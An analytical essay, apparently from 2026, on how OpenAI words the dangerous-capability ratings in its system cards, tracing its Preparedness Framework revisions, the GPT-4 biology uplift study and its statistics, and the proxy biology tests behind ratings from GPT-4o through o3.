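# How OpenAI words its dangerous-capability ratings, from "no meaningful uplift" to "precautionary High"

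## How OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities and what a rating triggers

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called a system card when it releases a major AI model. In it, OpenAI reports the safety tests that its staff and outside experts ran before release, and says whether it judges the model capable enough to help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. OpenAI makes this judgment under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The judgment determines which safeguards the company must have in place before release and, in the extreme case, whether it may continue developing the model.

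OpenAI justifies each rating in a sentence or two, and the style of these justifications has changed considerably. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025), for a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes long reports, says OpenAI believed that the model "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons", though it had tested only with unclassified information. Five months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* covered a model that can operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated that launch as High in biology and chemistry, the level that calls for special safeguards, while conceding that it had no definitive evidence of the capability in question. The two statements concern different weapons, so the second does not reverse the first. But the February statement expressed a belief about what the model could do, whereas in July OpenAI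 raised the rating without first concluding that the model had the capability.

### Who decides

Under OpenAI's current rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model in scope goes through automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert consultations, attempts by specialists to draw out harmful answers, or laboratory studies by third parties.

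The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group's participation; the text says the group has no power to "filibuster". These arrangements appeared in nearly the same words in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

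OpenAI's written commitments to outside checks have become looser. In the 2023 version, OpenAI committed to having qualified, independent third parties audit its evaluations, as often as the Safety Advisory Group decided or when leadership or the board asked. In the 2025 version, it commits to working with third-party evaluators if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". It also commits to publishing the tests it ran and its reasons for the deployment decision. Most outsiders never see the Capabilities Report or the group's discussion, so the wording of the card is a large part of the evidence they have.

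### The categories and their thresholds

OpenAI rates a model separately in each of several "tracked categories". In 2023 there were four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Since April 2025 there have been three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). To qualify, a capability must create a plausible and measurable path to severe harm that was not possible with earlier tools, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category, which it studies but does not rate. The denial in the deep research card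 therefore concerns a subject that OpenAI no longer has to rate in later cards.

In 2023 each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. For biology, Low meant that a model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. Medium meant that it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. Only High and Critical matter after April 2025. Here are both versions, in paraphrase.

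| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
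| Biology, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment | The same, without the clause about "anyone at all" and without nuclear and radiological threats |
| Cybersecurity, High | With tools, the model develops proofs-of-concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or carries out such operations from start to finish when given a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real attacks |
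| Cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, the model develops working exploits for unknown flaws, of all severity levels and across all software projects, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same, except that "all software projects" has become many hardened, real-world critical systems |

The biology threshold for High became narrower and clearer. A model that helps an expert invent something new but does little for a novice would have been High under the 2023 wording and is not High under the 2025 wording. The 2025 threshold concerns only novices, people with "a basic relevant technical background". In 2023 OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of the training it meant.

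OpenAI defines "counterfactual" help as help that the person would not have had with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Because that baseline is fixed, the bar doesn't rise as other companies' chatbots improve, and a model can count as giving meaningful help even if a rival product would have given the same help last year. Studies of uplift, the improvement in a person's performance with the model over other available tools, usually compare the model with whatever web search offers on the day of the study. It is harder for a model to show an improvement over that baseline than over the one in OpenAI's definition.

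Neither version puts a number on "meaningful". Both leave open how many novices would have to succeed, and how much faster or more often than without the model. The only quantity in the biology and cybersecurity definitions was in the 2023 Medium level for cybersecurity, which gave saving more than half the time on key tasks as an example. OpenAI removed that figure when it dropped the Medium level.

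In the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentator welcomed the new biology thresholds and called the cybersecurity ones "reworded but essentially unchanged". That seems to me too hasty a reading of the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems would not meet a definition that requires it to do so in all software projects, but it meets the 2025 definition. This difference began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, for a model named Astra that it described in almost exactly those terms.

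### What a rating triggers

Under the 2023 rules OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after it had added safeguards ("mitigations"), and ran the same tests both times. It could deploy a model only if the score after mitigation was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. Deep research passed under this rule: OpenAI rated it Medium in all four categories. (The copy of that card on OpenAI's website now prints the thresholds of April 2025, which played no part in the rating.)

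The 2025 version drops the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said "were not operationally involved" in its work. It also drops the second score, because OpenAI now considers rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". A model's rating now describes what it can do without safeguards, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI may deploy a model rated High once the Safety Advisory Group is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and once leadership agrees.

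The requirements for a High rating vary by category. In biology, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and protect it against misuse before outsiders get access. Typical measures are training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask for, and restricting some uses to vetted customers. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself acting harmfully when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, High requires only security controls. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer, and does not meaningfully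 increase the overall risk.

The April 2025 rule change affected the wording of the cards mainly by making it easier for OpenAI to rate a model High. Before the change, OpenAI could not sell a model whose final score was High, so it had to lower the score or hold the model back. Afterwards, it could release a High model with extra safeguards. Adding these safeguards also takes less work over time, since OpenAI expected most releases to reuse ones built for earlier models. OpenAI's later readiness to rate models High may therefore come partly from the new rules, rather than from changes in the models or in the company's caution.

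When OpenAI dropped Medium, readers lost a scale for placing models that were not yet High, which the LessWrong commentator regretted. OpenAI can still describe such a model in its own words, but it no longer has to choose between two defined labels. This makes it harder for readers to hold OpenAI to account for its assessment.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it gave its first Critical rating under that same framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said that the framework would have to evolve, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. The Astra announcement two weeks later still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed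 on September 3, with the model's release.

### Four biology tests that recur in the cards

OpenAI cannot test the biology threshold directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon. Instead, it uses proxy tests, mostly questions about laboratory work, and compares the model's answers with those of human experts. Four of these tests appear repeatedly.

In multimodal virology troubleshooting, the model must pick the correct statements about practical problems from virology experiments, presented in text and images. The expert baseline is 22.1%. In the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the model is given a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake, along with the disappointing result, and must explain in free text how to fix it. Experts' consensus answers scored 54%, and the median expert scored 42%.

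The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about things practitioners know but seldom write down. Its mark is 80%, which is again the score for a consensus of experts. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later, also covers errors in procedures, but scientists wrote these procedures from their own laboratory practice so that a model cannot have read them online. Its mark is 36.4%, the 80th percentile score in a group of experts with doctorates.

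"Above the expert baseline" can mean different things from one test to the next. Beating the median expert is a weaker result than beating four experts in five, and a consensus answer draws on more than one person's knowledge. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) still list ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting test.

A high score can overstate the danger. A model may explain to an expert who knows what to ask why a cell culture died, and still be of little use to a beginner who cannot describe what went wrong. A model that browses the web may also look up an answer that it could not have worked out, a problem OpenAI discussed at length in the deep research card. A low score can also understate the danger because users may later find better prompts or tools than the testers had, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound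 on ability. OpenAI acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would go about making a weapon.

In 2023 OpenAI imagined more direct evidence. The sample scorecard in the first framework described a test in which people with doctorates, and separately undergraduates, wrote instructions for developing a biological agent. Some had only a search engine, and others had a search engine and GPT. Comparing results with and without GPT measures uplift itself, but the sample had placeholders instead of percentages. In the deep research card, all six tests of biological and chemical threats put questions to the model alone.

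### How sure OpenAI has to be

Because the tests are imperfect, ratings depend heavily on how OpenAI handles doubt, but neither the 2023 nor the 2025 framework sets a standard of proof. Neither includes a probability, a required level of confidence, or a rule about who bears the burden of proof. In 2023 OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and asked the Safety Advisory Group to weigh the strength of the evidence. In 2025 it wrote that a determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that the new version does not discuss the details of the capability tests either.

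OpenAI's wording gives mixed hints about how certain it must be that a model has reached High before restrictions or safeguards apply. The 2023 restrictions took a cautious approach, applying to models that had reached High or that OpenAI *forecast* would reach it. The 2025 version requires safeguards for models that "reach" or "cross" the High threshold, which seems to require a positive finding. Yet the indicative thresholds mark the point at which a model *may* have reached a level, and if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI is to start work on safeguards before any formal determination.

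This language would fit two opposite standards. Under a rule-in standard, a model gets the higher rating only if the evidence shows that it crosses the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, it gets the higher rating unless the evidence shows that it does not.

Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model crosses the High threshold at 30% (the numbers in this example are not OpenAI's). A rule-in standard might require 90% confidence that a model crosses the threshold before rating it High, so this model would not be High. A rule-out standard might require 95% confidence that a model does not cross before rating it below High. The evaluators are only 70% confident of that, so the model would be High, even though the test results and the evaluators' opinion of the model are the same. These two standards give different ratings whenever the chance is above 5% and below 90%, which covers most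 cases in which evaluators are really uncertain.

The right standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C be the harm from safeguarding a model that did not need it, and L the harm from failing to safeguard one that did. If p is the chance that the model crosses the threshold, safeguards are worth having when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p is greater than C/(C + L). A cutoff of 5% therefore treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring 90% makes the false alarm nine times as bad, which is hard to defend when the danger is a biological weapon. The April 2025 rules matter here because OpenAI lowered C by letting High models go on sale and by reusing safeguards, and a lower C justifies a High rating on weaker evidence.

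Some of OpenAI's phrases show which standard it was applying. When OpenAI writes that a model "meets" a threshold, it is making a rule-in finding. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used rule-out reasoning when it wrote that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" for Astra. The July 2025 decision on ChatGPT agent was a precautionary High, meaning that OpenAI applied the High safeguards without finding that the model had crossed the High threshold. This outcome is not among the three that the 2025 framework lists for the Safety Advisory Group (crossed, not crossed, investigate further), but OpenAI presents those only as examples.

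## 2024: "at most a mild uplift", and help limited to experts

In January 2024, a few weeks after publishing the first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reported an attempt to measure uplift in people directly. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people who had the internet and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, with people who had only the internet. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to 25 people in each group, chosen at random.

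### How OpenAI ran and scored the GPT-4 study

Every participant worked through five written tasks from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The tasks covered five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three. The tasks involved no lab work, so a full score meant only that a person had written down the right information.

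A virologist from Gryphon graded the answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy (including every key step), completeness (including the practical details each step requires), and innovation (finding a new approach). The virologist did not know who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the grades. OpenAI also timed the participants and asked how hard they had found each task.

A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the steps that followed. Matthew Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing. The scoring rule makes sense if a failed step really ends the attempt, but it also makes scores more variable, so a real effect is harder to detect.

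With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was higher by 0.82 and 0.41 points, although OpenAI cautioned that this might only reflect the model's tendency to produce long answers. OpenAI found no clear difference in innovation, time or perceived difficulty. It wrote that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", and that this uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive".

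The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, which makes it hard to conclude that the model mainly helps people who already know the subject. OpenAI would write something close to that conclusion about its o1 models that autumn. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version, and OpenAI observed that they spent much of their time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, against 1% of the experts'. Even so, students with GPT-4 did about as well on magnification and formulation as experts without it. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from their results.

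### Why a non-significant result did not show a small effect

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each measure, task and group. Each test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the cutoff for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. No difference met the stricter cutoff, and none was significant under a Mann-Whitney test either.

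With so few people, this was the likely outcome even if GPT-4 did help. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 (it did not give the number), the cutoff fell from 5% to 0.1%. With n people on each side, the true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

d = (a + b) × √(2/n)

standard deviations, where a is 3.09 for a cutoff of 0.1% and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. For n = 25, d is about 1.1.

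If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2.5 points (a figure assumed for illustration), GPT-4 would have had to raise them by about 2.8 points to have a good chance of producing a statistically significant result. A true gain of 0.88 points would have had about a 3% chance of reaching significance with the correction, and about a one-in-three chance without it. OpenAI listed this as a limitation, writing that the sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected".

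"At most" implies an upper limit, which a confidence interval would provide but a non-significant test does not. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval around a gain of 0.88 points on one task runs from about −0.5 to 2.3, so the data for that task would be compatible with no effect or with one more than twice as large as measured.

Combining the five tasks gives a more sensitive test. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus (2024), an emeritus professor at New York University, based his criticism of the study on that footnote. He argued that a Bonferroni correction suits a search through many unrelated hypotheses, but this study had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. In his view, the correction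 hid an effect that OpenAI should have reported.

Marcus seems right about the main test, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, a larger share of experts scored at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's provisional mark for concern, with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able experts in one group could have affected several results. On the formulation task, which he also highlighted, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark, against one of the 25 without it. If five successes were spread at random among 50 people, the GPT-4 group would get at least four of them about one time in six. These numbers are a good reason to run a larger study, which Marcus also asked for.

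OpenAI's discussion of the results was more open to the possibility of uplift than its headline. OpenAI took the results to mean that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also noted that conventional statistics guard against false positives, whereas a false negative could be far more harmful when the subject is a biological weapon. But the summary was repeated more widely than the discussion. Bloomberg reported, in a story Marcus quoted, that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

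Walsh found an overstatement similar to OpenAI's in a study by RAND, a research institute, in which 15 three-person teams planned attacks with or without a chatbot. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although the study examined only planning.

### GPT-4o: Low in biology

OpenAI attached no rating to the January study. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, rated the company's next major model, which could converse by voice as well as in text. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in biology, writing that it "does not advance biological threat creation capabilities sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold". It also rated the model Low in cybersecurity and model autonomy, with nearly identical wording, and narrowly Medium in persuasion. OpenAI defined a model's overall rating as its highest in any category, so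 GPT-4o was Medium overall.

The main evidence for the biology rating was again an experiment with people. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about the same five stages with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version that did not refuse. It charted the pass rates but did not compare them in the text. In a forum post titled *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users" on these tasks, and that OpenAI showed this in a graph without saying so.

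In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Luca Righetti estimated from the chart that novices passed 20–30% of the time with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

A gain of that size seems larger than "Low" suggests, but it does not contradict the definitions. The Medium threshold was about help to experts, and High required that a person with basic training be able to create a threat, which takes more than good written answers. But the chart also covered experts, and OpenAI did not explain how much better they would have had to do for a Medium rating.

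### o1-preview and o1: Medium, for help to experts

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which it had trained to reason step by step before answering. In the models' card, OpenAI (2024) raised the biology rating to Medium. It found that they "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", which it said "meets our medium risk threshold". It called the risk "limited" because such experts already know a great deal, but added that the capability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments".

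OpenAI then said that the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because creating one takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December for the full version of o1, repeats this determination almost word for word in a section that now also covers chemical threats.

| Category | GPT-4o (August) | o1-preview and o1-mini (September) | o1 (December) |
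|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Low |

Several results supported the move to Medium. OpenAI asked 44 biologists to compare the models' answers to long questions about weapons with answers from human experts who had used the internet. OpenAI drew each human answer from the three best it had collected, so the standard was demanding. The biologists found o1-preview's answer more accurate 72% of the time and easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 52% and 54%.

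Six biologists also used o1-preview for a week to answer such questions. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online. This is thin evidence of uplift, since nobody measured how well the six did without the model. Still, all of it suggested some uplift, and OpenAI raised the rating.

Scores on the test of tacit knowledge, which is closer to laboratory practice, barely changed. On this test o1-preview scored 69.1% before safety training and 66.7% after it. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the same system card and had scored 69% in August, when OpenAI took the most common of 10 answers instead of 32. OpenAI nevertheless described o1-preview before safety training as "non-trivially outperforming GPT-4o". The improvement between the Low and the Medium rating was mostly in the quality of written plans and advice.

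### "Does not meaningfully uplift" is a paraphrase

None of OpenAI's three biology determinations from 2024 contains the phrase "does not meaningfully uplift", though it is an easy summary of OpenAI's position that year. The nearest wording is in the web version of the *GPT-4o System Card*, where OpenAI wrote that the voice feature "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". That sentence is about speech and covers all four Preparedness categories.

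The December card uses "meaningful uplift" to describe a gain in test scores, saying that o1 beat GPT-4o on virology troubleshooting by "a meaningful uplift of 18%". "Meaningfully improved assistance" comes from the thresholds in the 2023 framework, and Righetti used it when he restated OpenAI's claim about novices. In later cards, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card of August 2025, the question is whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice".

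In December OpenAI came closest to flatly denying meaningful help, writing that it believed o1 "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". It used the same words for deep research two months later. OpenAI was describing the version with safety training, so "cannot" partly meant that the model would refuse. Nine specialists also held 42 conversations with a version that did not refuse, and their final ratings were Medium for 10 and Low for 32. The released version refused the prompts behind the Medium ratings, and OpenAI rated it Low for these weapons.

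The paraphrase also overstates the biology denial. "Do not enable" means only that a novice using the model still couldn't finish a weapon, which could be true even if the model helped a great deal.

### The argument from hands-on skill

OpenAI argues that its models' help is limited to experts because making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, which a model cannot replace. Even if both points are true, a beginner may acquire enough skill to succeed if a model can explain why a culture died and what to check next. Such coaching could count as assistance under the 2023 threshold for High.

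OpenAI supported the first premise with evidence from history. While preparing the January study, it had found that dangerous protocols and troubleshooting tips were easier to get online than it expected. But bioterrorism is rare, which suggested to OpenAI that access to laboratories and expertise was the more likely bottleneck. This is reasonable evidence that information alone is not enough. However, it comes from a period when people could read documents but had no patient expert to question about them, so it doesn't show how much difference such an expert would make.

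OpenAI offered little direct evidence for the second premise. The tests in the September card included no novices, although the GPT-4o experiment a month earlier had. OpenAI reported that the models could not yet reliably carry out online laboratory tasks such as ordering DNA, but this measures whether a model can work alone, not whether it can coach someone. The remaining evidence was three sets of multiple-choice questions, covering faulty laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA), tacit knowledge, and DNA cloning (Cloning Scenarios).

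OpenAI called the ProtocolQA and cloning questions "an early indicator" and said it was developing full laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It released o1-preview without results from that work. Other researchers later ran laboratory trials with novices.

### Righetti's criticism of the tests

Righetti, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wrote in a personal capacity, argued that a proxy test can support a claim that a model is *not* dangerous only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it. Failing a test harder than that task proves little, as does passing an easier one. He judged the three sets of questions in the September card as follows.

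| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Probably | No. The final model scored 81%, and experts using Google about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge | Plausibly | Unclear. It scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no score for experts |
| Cloning Scenarios | No | It fell well short. It scored 39%, experts about 60%, and guessing gives 20% |

No test met both conditions. The cloning questions came closest to a failure, but their designers meant them to test whether a model could assist professional biologists. Experts needed special software and 10 minutes to an hour for each question. Also, making some weapons involves no cloning.

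Four of the five cloning scores in the card were exactly 39.4%, so Righetti also suspected a measurement error. A simpler explanation is that the scores tied by chance, which is common on such a short test. OpenAI listed 33 questions, so 39.4% is 13 right answers. The tie does mean that o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o on the one test where it was clearly behind the experts.

Righetti had another reason to distrust tests of a model working alone. In the September card, GPT-4o by itself scored about 0% on long questions about weapons, yet novices using GPT-4o had passed 50–70% of the time in August. He acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between. If it did not, a person who asks follow-up questions and checks answers gets far more out of a model than an automatic test does.

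He also noted that Anthropic, a rival developer, had tried to allow for improvements in how people use a model. Anthropic found that its Claude 3 model triggered none of its alarms. But it estimated a 30% chance that the model would trigger at least one within three months, and OpenAI published no such estimate.

Righetti praised OpenAI for publishing enough detail to make his analysis possible. He concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview was High, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either". OpenAI did not reply in the discussion under his post. A commenter who had created BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, added to the doubts. An earlier Claude model and GPT-4o had scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. The gap between the models differed across the two tests, although both should measure much the same skill.

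The December card filled some of the gaps, possibly in response to Righetti's post. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with open-ended questions and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. Every model scored below the median scientist's 42%. On BioLP-bench, o1 scored 33–34%, compared with 38% for experts. On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat the median expert's 57%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. On the virology test, o1 scored 59%, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison.

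The open-ended ProtocolQA result is the best support OpenAI published in 2024 for its claim about non-experts. The questions contain what OpenAI called "egregious errors" in common published procedures, and the models still did worse than a typical scientist at fixing them. But a comparison with experts doesn't show how much a novice could gain. A novice would presumably solve fewer of these problems than a scientist, and could learn something from a model that solves only a third of them.

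There was also some doubt about which model these scores described. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), complained that the December card was "largely not testing o1", meaning the model people could use. OpenAI had described the model in its own tests as "near-final" and warned that the exact numbers might differ. o1-preview's ProtocolQA score, for example, rose from 73% in the near-final version to 81% in the final one.

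### Lower ratings by default

OpenAI applied a rule-in standard throughout 2024. It raised its biology rating to Medium when it had positive evidence that the models helped experts, and kept the rating below High because it had no such evidence for novices. The significance tests in the January study worked the same way, with "GPT-4 makes no difference" as the default unless the data were strong enough to reject it.

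OpenAI wrote that the models "do not enable" non-experts, which presented a lack of evidence as a finding. This standard would have been clearer if OpenAI had written that it found no evidence of the models enabling them. OpenAI did allow for some doubt by giving the o1 models the same ratings after safety training as before, "to err on the side of caution", and, in December, by calling its results a lower bound on the risk. Neither step affected whether it could release the models, because the 2023 rules allowed release at Medium.

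A rule-out standard would probably have changed the September decision. OpenAI would have needed to show o1-preview clearly failing a test easier than coaching a novice, and the model's card contained no such result. OpenAI would have had to wait for better evidence, such as results from Los Alamos, or rate the model High and add safeguards until the rating fell to Medium.

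## February to June 2025: models "on the cusp" of helping novices

At the start of 2025 OpenAI still wrote that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. The *o3-mini System Card*, for a small reasoning model released on January 31, gives the reason that creating such threats takes laboratory skills that the models "cannot yet replace". OpenAI had given the same reason in the card for o1-preview, but without the word "yet".

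OpenAI dropped the denial 25 days later, in the deep research card of February 25. It wrote that several of its biology evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It added that this ability would cross the High threshold and that it expected models to reach it "in the near future". It rated deep research itself Medium in biology because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, the same reason it had given for o1.

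### The same sentence in April

OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, came out two days later. It also gives a Medium rating for helping experts, but contains neither the old denial about non-experts nor the new warning about novices. The omission makes some sense, since OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and as weaker than deep research on most of these tests. But the February warning was about "our models" in general, and OpenAI presumably still believed it.

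OpenAI (2025) repeated the sentence on April 16, in the card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. (Deep research ran on an early version of o3.) It added the introduction "As we wrote in our deep research system card" but otherwise kept the sentence unchanged, as well as the forecast about the near future and the promises of better safeguards and harder tests.

The text around it did change. The new framework had no Medium level, so OpenAI wrote only that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High. OpenAI also repeated a remark from the o1 and GPT-4.5 cards, absent from the deep research card, that the risk from helping experts is "limited" because they already know so much. The April summary is therefore slightly more reassuring than the deep research summary, although o3 did better on at least one important test.

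OpenAI had also changed the High threshold between the two cards, when it revised the framework in April. The February sentence fits the new threshold, which covers only novices and known threats, better than the one in force at the time. OpenAI was probably already drafting the new definition when it wrote the deep research card.

### What the tests showed

The table compares the four models. The long-form scores come from research versions that did not refuse dangerous questions, and the other scores come mainly from the released versions.

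| | o3-mini (Jan. 31) | Deep research (Feb. 25) | GPT-4.5 (Feb. 27) | o3 (April 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology rating | Medium | Medium | Medium | Below High |
| Statement about novices | "do not enable non-experts" | "on the cusp" | None | "on the cusp" |
| Long-form questions | Above 20%, or twice GPT-4o's rate, in four stages | Above 20% in all five stages | 0% to 59%, depending on the stage | Above 20% in all five stages |
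| Virology troubleshooting (average person: 40%) | 53% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (median expert: 42%) | 23% | 28% | 18% | Below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge (80th percentile of experts: 63%; consensus: 80%) | Below 63% | 72% | 72% | Between 63% and 80% |

The long-form questions are the closest of these tests to weapons work. Answering them requires the sensitive information a person would need at each of the five stages from OpenAI's GPT-4 study. OpenAI wrote the questions and marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific. A version of o1-preview without safety training marks the answers, and OpenAI checked its marks against a biosecurity expert's judgment.

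After safety training, deep research scored 0% on the stages involving physical steps because it refused to answer. The released versions of o3 and o4-mini also refused every question about operational planning. These results measure the safeguards, so only scores from before safety training indicate what a novice could get from a model after bypassing the safeguards.

In both cards OpenAI wrote that this test was approaching "saturation". The word usually means that scores are too close to the maximum for a test to tell good models apart, which makes it an odd word for scores described only as above 20%. For o3-mini, OpenAI had singled out stages where the model scored above 20% or doubled GPT-4o's rate, so 20% may have been its threshold for concern. If so, "saturation" meant that the models had passed that threshold and the test could no longer help to show that a model was below High.

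Between January and February, OpenAI's wording changed from "do not enable" to "on the cusp", but the scores changed much less, and it is hard to find a result that explains the new wording. Deep research beat o3-mini by two points on virology and five on ProtocolQA. It scored 72% on tacit knowledge, but o3-mini had scored 68% before safety training, and GPT-4o had scored 69% the previous August. On virology, the released version of deep research did worse than o1 had in December, though a version without safety training reached 62%. On BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, o3-mini had already matched the experts, and deep research beat them.

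OpenAI may instead have been looking at the trend. It referred to "current trends of rapidly increasing capability", and it was already developing o3, so it may have seen scores it had not yet published. Or the January denial may have been too strong, and OpenAI corrected it with the February wording, which was easier to defend.

### What experts thought about novices

OpenAI also had biosecurity experts from the company Signature Science try to design new biological threats with a version of deep research that did not refuse. They found it clearly better than o1 at connecting ideas from different sources. However, none of the 31 scenarios that OpenAI analyzed reached High or Critical, and the model never gave an answer that was both novel and feasible. The test was relevant to the 2023 threshold for experts, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could help beginners copy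 a known weapon.

A second group of experts did consider novices. They concluded, from OpenAI's test results and their own limited use of the model, that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" by it. This was the most direct evidence in the card for a rating below High, but a model could help a novice a great deal without "fully" enabling them, and an above-average novice might need less help. The experts also relied partly on the proxy tests, so their opinion was not an independent check on those tests.

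The o3 card has no such judgment. Its case for a rating below High in biology consists of four proxy tests, one of which now supported that rating less strongly. In December, every model had scored below the median scientist on open-ended ProtocolQA. A version of o3 with web browsing and without safety training now beat the median, but not the experts' consensus score. OpenAI noted that online discussion of the questions might have helped models on this test.

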